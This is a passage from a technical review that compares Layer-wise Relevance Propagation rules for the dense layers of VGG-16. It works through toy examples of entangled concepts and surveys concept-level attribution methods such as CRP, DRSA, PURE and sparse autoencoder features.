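For LRP-γ, the function ρ adds γ times the positive part of each weight to that weight. Setting both ε and γ to zero gives LRP-0. Each layer has its own ε and γ, which can be searched by trying different values and scoring the resulting maps.

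Testing five values of γ for each of VGG-16's sixteen layers would mean trying about 150 billion combinations. Pahde and colleagues reduce this number by using the same γ for all layers in a group and searching over a grid. With three groups, for example, five values would make only 125 combinations. They then score the combinations with tests from their five families, so the best values can differ depending on the aim.

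This search can show whether the dense layers should use a rule closer to LRP-0 or to the z+ rule, the two ends of the γ scale. It can't compare LRP-0 with LRP-ε because it varies only γ. Pahde and colleagues describe γ = 0 as equivalent to LRP-ε, which is accurate only if ε is negligible.

*EVO-LRP* (2025) replaces the grid with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, which draws a batch of random settings, scores them and shifts the next batch towards the best ones. In one version, all layers use the same rule but each has its own parameter value, so ε could be large in the dense layers and tiny elsewhere. This is closer to the missing comparison, but the algorithm changes all the layers at once, so even if the best setting has a large ε in the dense layers, the improvement may come from the convolutional ones.

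Weaknesses in the test used to score settings can also lead a search to a poor choice. If the score does not depend on the class being explained, as is largely the case with the CLEVR-XAI masks, the search can select rules that lose class information. Pixel-flipping may favor settings that exploit the network's sensitivity to unnatural images. Checking the chosen setting with a different kind of test, on images that the search did not use, would give some protection against both problems.

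None of these studies isolates the choice between LRP-0 and LRP-ε in the dense layers, and neither do the 2025 stability tests by Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan. A direct test may exist elsewhere, but it would be informative only with a fairly large ε. An informative test would keep the convolutional rules fixed, set ε in the lower dense layers to, for example, 0, 0.1 and 1 times the typical pre-activation, and explain at least two classes for each image.

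## The argument from entangled concepts

No published comparison settles the choice between LRP-0 and LRP-ε in the dense layers, so the main argument for LRP-0 there is theoretical and comes from the 2019 overview of LRP. The upper layers of VGG-16 have only about four neurons per class, so the concepts that make up the classes probably have to share neurons and become entangled. LRP-0 suits these layers because it stays close to the function and its gradient, which makes it insensitive to this entanglement.

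*EVO-LRP* repeats the argument more briefly, saying that the upper layers represent "overlapping class concepts", but comments that such intuitions have "not been rigorously validated in practice". Kohlbrenner and colleagues similarly complained that earlier work that varied the rule by layer defended its choices "only based on human observation". *Software for dataset-wide XAI* treats LRP-0's closeness to the gradient as its main fault, because gradients in deep networks are often noisy. If the 2019 argument is right, this closeness must have some benefit in the dense layers that makes up for the noise.

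The meaning of "upper" varies between papers, so readers who look up the recommendation may need to check which end of the network is meant. Sarpong and Commey list LRP-γ as the rule for the upper layers of deep classifiers, the reverse of the overview's advice. Bermúdez Schettino (2022), in *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defines the lower layers as those next to the output, but then reproduces the overview's table, which assigns LRP-γ to the "lower" layers. His list by layer number is unambiguous because it uses LRP-0 from layer 31 onwards, where the dense layers of VGG-16 are.

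### Four neurons per class

VGG-16 has 4,096 neurons in each hidden dense layer and 1,000 classes, so the figure of four neurons per class is correct, but it is a heuristic and doesn't measure entanglement, because classes can share concepts. Ten yes-or-no attributes are enough to tell 1,024 classes apart, so a layer of 4,096 neurons with one attribute each could in principle serve 1,000 classes without any mixing. A network with the same layer size that only separated roosters from hens would have 2,048 neurons per class, and it could still represent the concept "comb" across a hundred of them, because training optimizes the outputs whether or not each neuron has a single meaning.

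The count also fits the overview's other recommendations badly. Montavon's VGG-16 code, which follows the overview, applies LRP-ε to the two uppermost convolutional blocks. Each layer in these blocks has 512 pattern detectors, or about half a detector per class, so by this reasoning these layers should be more entangled than the dense ones and need LRP-0 more. The last block has 25,088 outputs, or 25 per class, but they come from the same 512 detectors applied at 49 positions.

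The handwritten-digit network in the same tutorial has 30 and 10 neurons per class in its two hidden layers, yet the text still recommends LRP-0 at the top and LRP-ε just below. A shortage of neurons therefore can't be the reason for that choice of rules.

It is still plausible that concepts are entangled in the dense layers of VGG-16, and experiments on individual neurons provide more direct evidence of this than a count does. The consequences of such entanglement are more interesting, but assessing them requires clarifying what "insensitive" means.

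### Two concepts in two neurons

Suppose that two neurons carry one concept each, with activations u = 2 and v = 1. In a picture of a rooster, u might stand for the comb and v for the grass. The next layer mixes the two concepts, and the output takes half of each mixed neuron:

h1 = u + v = 3
h2 = u − v = 1
output = ½ h1 + ½ h2 = 2

As long as v is below 2, both mixed neurons are active and the two v terms cancel, so the output equals u. Ideally, an explanation would give all the relevance to u.

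With LRP-0 at the output, h1 receives 1.5 and h2 receives 0.5. If the lower layer also uses LRP-0, h1 passes 1 to u and 0.5 to v, while h2 passes 1 to u and −0.5 to v. The totals are 2 for u and 0 for v, which is correct even though both hidden neurons carry both concepts. The table shows the results of using other rules in the lower layer for v = 1 and v = 1.9. The output is 2 in both cases.

| Rule in the lower layer | Relevance of (u, v) at v = 1 | Relevance of (u, v) at v = 1.9 |
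|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | (1.88, 0.03) | (1.48, 0.45) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (1.25, 0.125) | (0.89, 0.67) |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | (2, 0) | (1.1, 0.9) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (1.67, 0.33) | (1.1, 0.9) |
| z+ rule | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.05, 0.95) |

The z+ rule ignores the negative contribution of v to h2, so nothing offsets the positive relevance that v receives from h1. At v = 1.9, nearly half the relevance goes to a concept that has no effect on the output. LRP-αβ gives the right answer at v = 1 only because the positive contributions to h2 happen to be exactly twice as large as the negative ones.

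LRP-ε fails for a different reason. It keeps the negative contribution but damps h2 more than h1 because h2 has the smaller activation. As a result, the two v terms no longer balance. With ε = 0.1, the error is negligible at v = 1 and considerable at v = 1.9, where h2's activation has dropped to 0.1.

This leak is only partly an error, though. If v rises from 1.9 to 2.01, h2 switches off and the output becomes ½(u + v), so v then matters as much as u. The LRP-0 relevances jump from (2, 0) to about (1, 1). With ε = 0.1 they change gradually, and v's relevance of 0.45 at v = 1.9 is part of that transition. The same damping therefore makes LRP-ε sensitive to mixing and its maps more stable.

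### Why the mixing cancels

The result for LRP-0 does not depend on the numbers in the example. Let W be the matrix of weights into any hidden layer, and V the matrix of weights out of it. Inactive neurons pass no relevance on, so we can leave them out and assume that every neuron in the layer is active. Suppose we now mix the neurons with an invertible matrix M, by multiplying W and the layer's biases by M, and V by the inverse of M. If the mixed neurons are also all active, the inverse cancels M, and the layer above receives the same pre-activations.

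To see that the relevances below the layer stay the same, write s for the list of ratios R_k / z_k in the layer above. Mixing changes neither the pre-activations there nor the relevances that arrive from further up, so s stays the same. Under LRP-0, the ratio of relevance to activation passes backwards through the weights alone. For the neurons beneath the hidden layer, these ratios are

WᵀVᵀs

before the mixing, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places, and

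(MW)ᵀ(VM⁻¹)ᵀs = WᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀVᵀs = WᵀVᵀs

after it. The neurons beneath have the same activations in both cases, so they also have the same relevances, and so does every layer further down, whatever rules apply there.

In the example, M turns the pair (u, v) into (u + v, u − v). With LRP-ε, a diagonal matrix of gates sits between Mᵀ and (M⁻¹)ᵀ, so these two matrices generally cancel only if every neuron in the layer has the same gate. At ε = 1 and v = 1, the gates of h1 and h2 are 0.75 and 0.5. LRP-γ and the z+ rule also correct each neuron separately. Rescaling a single neuron, the simplest kind of mixing, leaves the LRP-γ map unchanged, but adding or subtracting neurons changes it.

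If LRP-0 is used in every layer from the logit to the pixels, the result follows because LRP-0 is then equivalent to gradient × input, and the mixed and unmixed networks compute the same function near the input. The matrix version requires LRP-0 only for the weights on either side of the mixed layer, so it also covers composites.

In VGG-16, using LRP-0 in all three dense layers makes the explanation independent of any such mixing in the two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons. The explanation can still depend on mixing among the 25,088 convolutional outputs beneath them, because a different rule usually applies below those outputs. If only the output layer uses LRP-0 and the layers below it use a sizeable ε, as in the table's LRP-ε rows, the explanation can depend on mixing in any of these layers.

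The property is a limited form of implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same explanation. Sarpong and Commey write that LRP has this property only for the standard rules on specific architectures, and that bespoke rules can break it. Even this claim is too strong, because two standard rules, LRP-ε and z+, break it in the example, which is a plain ReLU network. Both rules give v some relevance when h1 and h2 carry the concepts and none when each concept has its own neuron.

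The proof does not cover the relevances inside the mixed layer. These are 1.5 and 0.5, compared with 2 and 0 in a layer with one neuron per concept, and only the total is the same. LRP-0 therefore doesn't help a user who inspects individual neurons in an upper layer rather than a map of the pixels. Finding the relevance of u in that layer requires knowing which combination of neurons represents it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) searches for such combinations.

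The requirement that M be invertible also fails when a layer holds more concepts than it has neurons, because no matrix can then recover them all. Suppose three concepts share two neurons, h1 = u + w and h2 = v + w, and the layer above is meant to output u. Its best available estimate may be h1, which also contains w. With u = 2, v = 1 and w = 1, the output is 3, and LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 2 to u and 1 to w. This correctly accounts for the output, because the interference from w is part of what the network computes, and a faithful rule has to show it.

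The 2019 argument begins with a shortage of neurons, which is when we would expect this kind of interference. If each class needs several concepts of its own, such as a comb, a beak and a certain kind of tail, 1,000 classes could easily need more concepts than the 4,096 neurons available.

### Concepts that interact

So far the concepts have only been added and subtracted. Upper layers presumably also combine them in ways that are not linear, for example by responding only when two concepts are present together. The minimum of two activations is a simple case, and a ReLU network can compute it exactly:

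min(u, v) = u − ReLU(u − v)

At u = 2 and v = 1, the output is 2 − 1 = 1. LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 2 to the first hidden neuron, which copies u, and −1 to the second. The first neuron passes all its relevance to u. The second receives contributions of 2 from u and −1 from v, so it passes −2 to u and 1 to v. The total relevance is 0 for u and 1 for v.

This is right in the sense that the minimum equals v near this point, so small changes in u don't affect the output. But setting u to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, just as setting v to zero does. If the output means "comb and feathers both present", it is hard to defend an explanation that gives the comb no credit because the feathers were a little fainter. The credit also depends on which activation is smaller. With u = 1.01 the relevances are still (0, 1), but with u = 0.99 they become (0.99, 0).

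Shapley values, which come from game theory, assign 0.5 to each of the two concepts. The method starts from a baseline in which all inputs are zero, switches the inputs on one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Neither concept produces any output alone, so the one switched on second gets the full 1, and each concept comes second in half of the orders.

A network can also compute the minimum in other ways. The next table compares three of them at the same point, with LRP-0 in the output layer and the named rule in the layer below.

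| How the network computes the minimum | LRP-0 | LRP-ε, ε = 1 | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| u − ReLU(u − v) | (0, 1) | (0.33, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| v − ReLU(v − u) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| ½(u + v) − ½ReLU(u − v) − ½ReLU(v − u) | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.63) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The z+ rule can give all the credit to u, all of it to v, or half to each, although the three networks have the same output for every pair of activations. The equal split matches the Shapley values, but only by coincidence. LRP-0 gives the same attribution for all three networks, so it is again insensitive to the encoding, but it still leaves out a concept that is necessary for the output.

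Insensitivity to entanglement is a kind of consistency, but a consistent rule can still be unhelpful. Shapley values are equally consistent here, because they depend only on the network's outputs and not on its hidden neurons. Integrated gradients is too, and it gives (0, 1) on the straight path from zero. The three methods give different attributions even though they all have the property praised in the 2019 argument.

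The earlier mixing example also contains some interaction. The output equals u only while both mixed neurons are active. If u is zero and v is 1, h2 is off and the output is 0.5, so v alone has some effect. The Shapley values are 1.75 for u and 0.25 for v. Whether LRP-0's answer of (2, 0) is ideal therefore depends on whether one wants to explain the output near the actual image or its difference from the output for a blank image.

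### Signals and distractors

A different objection applies even to a purely linear model, with no interaction and no ReLU. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, construct data with two inputs. The first is the sum of a signal s, which the model should recover, and a distractor d, which has nothing to do with it. The second contains only the distractor:

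x1 = s + d
x2 = d

The best linear model subtracts the second input from the first, x1 − x2 = s, so its weights are 1 and −1. With signal s = 0.5 and distractor d = 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2, the output is 0.5, and LRP-0 gives relevances of 2.5 and −2. The second input carries no signal, but its relevance is four times as large as the output in magnitude. If the distractor increases to 10, the relevances become 10.5 and −10, although the signal and the output do not change.

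Kindermans and colleagues conclude that LRP does not give the correct explanation even for a linear model. They want the relevance to show where the signal is in the data, which would make the correct explanation (0.5, 0). The weights are a poor guide to where the signal is because they depend as much on what the model has to cancel as on what it has to detect.

However, x2 should have relevance under the definition of faithfulness used for LRP, because the model uses it. Setting x2 to zero raises the output from 0.5 to 2.5, which is exactly the change predicted by its relevance of −2. Similarly, a photograph classifier might subtract the overall brightness of the background from that of the bird, and an explanation that omitted the background would hide part of the computation. The example is better understood as showing a difference between what the model computes and what in the data is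 informative than as showing an error in LRP-0.

It does show where the protection against entanglement ends. Suppose there is another layer beneath x1 and x2, in which s and d have a neuron each. LRP-0 then divides the 2.5 at x1 into 0.5 for s and 2 for d, and passes the −2 at x2 to d. The totals are 0.5 for s and 0 for d, so the distractor cancels, by the same calculation as for u and v. This cancellation takes place one layer below the mixing, and if x1 and x2 are pixels, there is no such layer. Mixing therefore affects an LRP-0 explanation only in the layer where the user reads it.

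The remedy in the 2017 paper, PatternAttribution, learns the direction of the signal from data. For each neuron it computes how strongly every input varies together with the neuron's output y:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

In the example, y equals s, so if the signal and the distractor are independent, the first input has a coefficient of 1 and the second a coefficient of 0. The backward pass then replaces each weight with the product of the weight and its coefficient, which gives relevances of 0.5 and 0. For ReLU neurons, PatternAttribution estimates the coefficients from the inputs that activate the neuron, because the weights have to cancel the distractor only when the neuron is active.

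Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16. They estimated the signal at each neuron, subtracted it from the neuron's input, and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could still predict the neuron's output. A good estimate leaves little to predict. In the higher layers, estimates in the direction of the weight vector did not do much better than random directions, which suggests that the weights there largely serve to cancel distractors. The simple covariance formula worked well in the convolutional layers, but in the dense layers the remainder was still considerably correlated with the output, and the version adapted to ReLUs did best. Distractors in the dense layers therefore seem to depend on which neurons are active, and a single linear correction does not remove them.

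This measurement cannot evaluate LRP-0, which in effect treats the entire input as signal and so leaves a remainder of zero. A second test, pixel-flipping with patches of 9 × 9 pixels, did include LRP-0. The class probability fell fastest, by a large margin, with the ReLU version of PatternAttribution. LRP-0 came next, only slightly ahead of the estimate based on weight vectors, and the simple covariance formula did worse than both. But the test used LRP-0 in every layer, down to the pixels, where shattered gradients would spoil the map with or without distractors. The result is fair evidence against using LRP-0 throughout a network, but it provides little evidence about using the rule only in three dense layers.

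PatternAttribution also has a drawback that matters most in the dense layers. In later tests on VGG-16, its maps converged in the same way as those of the z+ rule. Filtering out distractors can apparently also remove information about the class.

### What the argument supports

For someone who has already decided to use LRP in the dense layers and wants a pixel map, the 2019 argument does support the conclusion that the map should not depend on how the hidden dense layers encode their concepts, since the user never sees those layers. Using LRP-0 throughout the dense layers meets this requirement for any invertible mixing of active neurons. The z+ rule, LRP-γ, and LRP-ε with a large ε do not.

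With the common default of ε = 10⁻⁶, mixing has no practical effect on LRP-ε. In the example with v = 1.9, the rule would give v about nine millionths of a unit of relevance. So the argument can only count against values of ε that are a sizeable fraction of the pre-activations. Users choose such values deliberately to damp weakly activated neurons, and the argument leaves open how much dependence on the encoding they should accept in exchange.

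This conclusion also depends little on whether the layers really are entangled. If each neuron carried a single concept, LRP-0 would give the same map as for a mixed layer. Measuring entanglement might show how badly the other rules are likely to do, but it would not change how well LRP-0 does.

Experiments provide little direct evidence on this argument. In *EVO-LRP*, a tuned LRP-αβ scored 1.46 for faithfulness on VGG-16 and ImageNet, against 0.086 for LRP-0 and 0.058 for a tuned LRP-ε. These scores are hard to interpret, though one would not expect such a gap if entanglement in the dense layers were a serious problem for rules that separate positive from negative contributions. The paper defines the measure as the absolute value of a correlation, so a score above 1 should be impossible. LRP-ε with a tiny ε amounts to LRP-0, so a successful search over ε should have scored at least about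 as well as LRP-0. The compared methods also use different rules in the convolutional layers, where LRP-0 is known to do badly, so the gap may not come from the dense layers.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests composites with LRP-ε in the dense layers and different values of γ in the convolutional ones. One of its tests, GridPG, arranges images of different classes in a grid and checks whether the relevance for a class falls on the right image. At the input, performance was highly sensitive to γ, and high values did well. At the final layer where the test can locate relevance, LRP-ε already did well, about as well as gradient × input and integrated gradients.

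Relevance at that point has not yet passed through the convolutional layers below, so the rule in the upper layers had delivered it to roughly the right place. The paper's explanation for the good results at the input is that LRP-γ preserves the sign of the relevance that arrives from above. This supports using a rule close to the gradient in the dense layers, as the 2019 overview recommends, but for a simpler reason. Such a rule keeps the evidence for a class separate from the evidence against it, which would be necessary even in a network with one concept per neuron.

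## Relevance for concepts instead of single neurons

Entanglement could distort the relevance that LRP assigns to the pixels, or it could leave the pixel map intact but make the relevance of a single upper-layer neuron hard to interpret. LRP-0 avoids the distortion but doesn't make a single neuron's relevance easier to interpret. In the earlier example with a comb (u = 2) and grass (v = 1), the mixed neurons h1 = u + v and h2 = u − v receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5, instead of the 2 for the comb and 0 for the grass.

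Several methods therefore assign relevance to concepts. Nearly all of them have been tried outside the dense layers of image classifiers, so their implications for those layers are partly inferred.

### Neurons that respond to several concepts

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked for mixed neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. For each of the layer's 2,048 neurons, they collected the 100 test images that activated it most and cropped them to the part that mattered for the activation. They compared the crops using CLIP, a model that represents similar images by similar lists of numbers, and sorted each neuron's crops into two clusters. For a few hundred neurons, the crops within each cluster were much more alike than the unsorted crops. One of these neurons responded to both printed letters and orcas. Most of the remaining neurons in the layer seemed to respond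 to one kind of thing, such as chains or seashores.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The features can't each have their own neuron, so they lie along directions that combine several neurons. This works reasonably well if each feature is rare, because features that share neurons will seldom occur together and interfere.

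However, polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features. Some neurons may also appear polysemantic only because of how they are measured. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a language-model neuron can seem to respond to several concepts because they share a word form. For example, a neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may only be detecting the word "bank".

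These results weaken the argument from four neurons per class, since neurons can mix concepts even when there is no shortage of neurons. ResNet-34 has 512 neurons in its penultimate layer, about half a neuron per ImageNet class, and ResNet-101 has 2,048, about two per class. Sorting the crops helped less on ResNet-34, which may mean that its neurons are less polysemantic even though it has fewer per class. Dreyer and colleagues leave a proper comparison between architectures to later work.

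Some evidence from image classifiers supports the claim that upper layers are the most entangled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. But it describes neurons in the first layers of language models as extremely polysemantic, so depth alone is a poor guide to how entangled a layer is.

### Restricting the backward pass to chosen neurons

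Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs the ordinary backward pass but lets relevance through only at chosen neurons. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, add a mask m_k to the formula for each share:

R_j←k = ( z_jk / z_k ) · m_k · R_k

The mask is 1 for the chosen neurons of a layer and 0 for the rest. If the user chooses no neurons in a layer, all relevance passes through it. In a convolutional layer, the mask applies to a whole filter, which detects one pattern at every position. Choosing the class "dog" and a filter that responds to fur gives a map of where fur contributed to the "dog" logit, and the map's values add up to the size of that contribution.

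Achtibat and colleagues find out what a filter detects by collecting the images in which it received the most relevance, instead of those that activated it most. Relevance and activation can differ a great deal. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, four filters responded to buttons and keys with similar activations. For the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons received positive relevance and a filter for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed.

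The experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet use LRP-ε in the dense layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and the flat rule in the first layer. The filters studied are convolutional, so in VGG-16 the relevance propagates back through all three dense layers before the mask selects any of it.

CRP divides the ordinary LRP pixel map into parts, but it can't make the map as a whole more faithful. Below the mask, every step is linear in the relevance that arrives from above, so the maps for all the filters in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. The parts are as mixed as the neurons. In the comb-and-grass example with LRP-0, someone who looked only at the map for h1 would conclude that the grass had counted as evidence, although its relevance cancels in the total.

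Achtibat and colleagues treat single filters as concepts in most of their experiments, but they accept that a concept can span several filters. One filter they examined responds mainly to the white lettering of watermarks, but also to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, so they advise against simply deleting it.

To check the effect of the watermark filters, the researchers took a photograph of a safe and set the 20 most relevant filters in the watermark region to zero, one after another. The classifier's confidence changed, but the filters were not decisive for recognising the safe. This experiment tests whether the filters matter in one image, but it provides little evidence about whether CRP measures their importance better than other methods.

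A user study provides better evidence that CRP helps people. Participants, 25 for each method, saw explanations of two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around the image, and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. With CRP maps and example images, they recognised an influence in 89.1% of cases and correctly ruled one out in 72.6%. Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from the last convolutional layer, came second with 74.9% and 52.6%. Integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Participants also rated the CRP explanations as the least clear. Since they saw the maps and example images together, the study can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the relevance.

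### Rotating a layer before reading its relevance

If concepts lie along directions that combine several neurons, one can rotate the layer's activation space so that each concept has its own axis. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, by Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, does this by inserting a virtual layer into the trained network. This layer multiplies the activations a by a rotation matrix and then by its inverse, so the network's output doesn't change. Between the two multiplications, the activations are expressed in terms of concepts.

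Let U_k be the matrix whose columns are the directions that belong to concept k. All the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The value of the concept is U_kᵀa. Ordinary LRP brings relevance down to the layer, and LRP-0 carries it through the virtual layer. The concept then receives

R_k = (U_kᵀa) · (U_kᵀc)

where c is the list of ratios R_j / a_j for the active neurons and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. These are the same ratios of relevance to activation that appeared in the analysis of LRP-ε.

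In the comb-and-grass example, a = (3, 1) and the relevances are 1.5 and 0.5, so c = (0.5, 0.5). The comb's direction is (0.71, 0.71) and the grass's is (0.71, −0.71). The formula gives the comb a relevance of 2.83 × 0.71 = 2 and the grass 1.41 × 0 = 0. They would have the same relevances if each had its own neuron.

For any rotation, the concepts' relevances add up to the total for the layer. If LRP-0 also passes them back through the first half of the virtual layer, each original neuron receives exactly the relevance it had before. The virtual layer therefore leaves the overall pixel map unchanged, whichever rules apply in the lower layers. This would not hold for the z+ rule, which would leave out the negative entry in the direction for the grass.

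The rotation is hard to choose because the user doesn't know the directions for comb and grass in advance. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the directions with the highest average relevance over a set of images. These have a closed-form solution as the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the activations, so it could return a direction that varies greatly but has no effect on the output.

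Maximizing relevance is a different aim from isolating a single concept, however. In the example, PRCA would pick the direction (0.85, 0.53), which has a relevance of 2.12, more than the comb's 2. The remaining direction has −0.12. PRCA would pick the same direction for a set of images if both neurons were always active and u and v averaged 2 and 1.

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) comes closer to separating concepts. It divides the layer into several groups of directions, favouring divisions in which the groups have very high relevance in some images and relevance is spread fairly evenly between them. For the class "basketball", its four groups corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. But DRSA can fail on the small example too. A group for the grass would have no relevance, so DRSA would score the original neurons, with relevances of 1.5 and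 0.5, higher than the correct division into 2 and 0. Both methods find components of the evidence, which are often recognisable concepts but don't have to be.

Chormai and colleagues tested the methods on a middle layer (the last in the fourth convolutional block) of two versions of VGG-16, and on layers of NFNet-F0 and ResNet-18. They used LRP-γ for VGG-16. They learned a separate rotation for each class from 20 positions in each of 500 images. They evaluated the methods with a form of pixel-flipping that uses 16 × 16 patches, where a lower score is better.

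| Network | Whole layer | One PRCA direction | Four random groups | Four DRSA groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, TorchVision | 5.97 | 5.36 | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| VGG-16, NetDissect | 4.98 | 4.91 | 3.47 | 2.53 |
| NFNet-F0 | 3.75 | 3.84 | 3.39 | 1.96 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 3.23 | 2.16 |

On the TorchVision version of VGG-16, keeping a single PRCA direction out of 512 improved the faithfulness score from 5.97 to 5.36, a gain larger than this network's largest error bar of 0.30. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the full layer contains inhibitory signals that hide mildly relevant parts of the image, and that the projection removes them. The gain on the other VGG-16 is too small to mean much, and the score got slightly worse on the remaining two networks. It also got worse on both versions of VGG-16 when Shapley values replaced LRP. Keeping only one direction discards relevance, so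 the gain isn't evidence that separating concepts makes the complete explanation more faithful.

The DRSA scores look much better partly because they come from a different procedure. It removes the most relevant patches of all four maps in parallel, which favors maps that highlight different parts of the object. On the TorchVision network, even a random division lowered the score from 5.97 to 4.07, about three fifths of the total improvement. The further drop to 2.81 shows that DRSA finds more distinct parts than a random division does. The four maps still sum to the ordinary LRP map, so ordinary pixel-flipping would give their sum the same score as LRP.

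*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds a direction in VGG-16 for each of several concepts that people have labelled in photographs of faces, then adjusts the directions until they are nearly orthogonal. Before the adjustment, the LRP maps for "blond hair" and "necktie" had negative relevance in each other's regions, because the two seldom occur together in the data. The maps were cleaner afterwards, but the evidence for this is visual. Changing a direction also changes the quantity that LRP explains, so a cleaner map isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the network.

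### Splitting one neuron by what feeds it

PURE keeps the layer's axes unchanged and splits polysemantic neurons one at a time. It assumes that a neuron that responds to both orcas and letters receives its input from different lower-layer neurons in each case.

For each of the 100 images that activate the neuron most, PURE divides the neuron's activation a_k among the neurons in the layer below. The share of a lower neuron i is a_i · ∂a_k/∂a_i, which is LRP-0 in a ReLU network. This gives one list of shares per image. A clustering algorithm sorts the lists into, say, two groups, and the centre of each group defines a virtual neuron. For a new image, PURE recalculates the shares and assigns the neuron to the nearest centre.

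The shares work better than activations because they include only what contributed to the neuron's activation. For example, one neuron in ResNet-101 responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its images also contain boats or aeroplanes, which change the activations of the whole layer but have little influence on the shares. Measured with CLIP, PURE separated the image crops better than clustering by activations did in all three ResNets and with two to five clusters. Its results were close to those from DINOv2, an image model used to sort the crops directly by appearance.

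This measure of purity depends on which images CLIP treats as similar. One neuron in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so the measure would count splitting the neuron as an improvement even though it may detect a single feature. Dreyer and colleagues did not test whether the virtual neurons predict the network's output better than the original neuron. The method also assigns each image to one virtual neuron, so it can't divide the neuron's relevance between an orca and lettering in the same image.

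### Sparse autoencoder features in language models

PRCA and DRSA rotate a layer's activation space, so they can't produce more orthogonal directions than the layer has neurons. If the layer holds more features than neurons, they can't give each feature its own axis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't have this limit. It is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a much larger set. The reconstruction is imperfect, so analyses usually add an error term for what the features leave out.

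Most of this work concerns language models. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applied LRP to SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using LRP-0 in the linear layers and special rules for the other components. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". A unit's score is its relevance divided by its activation, times the change in its activation between two versions of a sentence.

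Faithfulness here describes a set of units, called a circuit, rather than a heat map. The test replaces every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and measures how much of the model's performance remains, with a score of 1 meaning all of it. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The feature circuits were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, which required ten steps of calculation.

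This looks like strong evidence that separating features helps, but removing the error terms for the model's main stream of activations severely damaged performance, so the features missed something important. The comparison with neurons also depends on which numbers count as neurons.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) argues that earlier studies compared SAE features with a poor baseline, the entries of each dense block's output. A dense block computes a wide layer of activations and then multiplies them by a matrix, so the entries of its output are mixtures of those activations. Arora and colleagues instead used the wide layer, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately. On the same kind of verb task in Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining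 gap to SAE features, and about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness.

Some of these neurons were easy to interpret as well. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Arora and colleagues picked 23 meaningful neurons from the 257 with high relevance and grouped them by role. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. However, they chose the 23 by hand, and they acknowledge that a full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily.

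Later comparisons don't all agree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B are about ten times smaller than neuron circuits, but about equally necessary for the task and equally specific to it. Its size comparison used a method based on integrated gradients, which may have disadvantaged neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), however, calls many learned features "neurons in disguise" in its title. It examines transcoders, which replace a whole dense block with a wider, sparser one, and finds that the features that vary between training runs are mostly those that don't line up with a neuron.

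On current evidence, SAE features may give a shorter description than neurons, but a faithful description does not require them. The rules used in the backward pass can matter far more than the choice between features and neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP and a plain gradient method on GPT-2 Large, without an SAE, by comparing each method's estimates with the measured effect of swapping activations. For the outputs of the dense blocks, the correlation was 0.006 for the gradient method and 0.956 for RelP. RelP uses LRP-0 in the linear layers, where it is equivalent to the gradient, so the improvement came from RelP's rules for normalisation and activation functions.

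LRP isn't essential for working with such features either. *From What to How* (2025) estimates the effect of switching off individual latent components of CLIP by multiplying each activation by its gradient, as PURE does.

### A missing link to the choice of rule

These studies choose an LRP rule in advance and vary the units to which it assigns relevance. None of them measures how entangled a layer is and then checks whether one rule does better there than another. Most examine convolutional layers or language models, which leaves the two hidden dense layers of VGG-16 largely unstudied.

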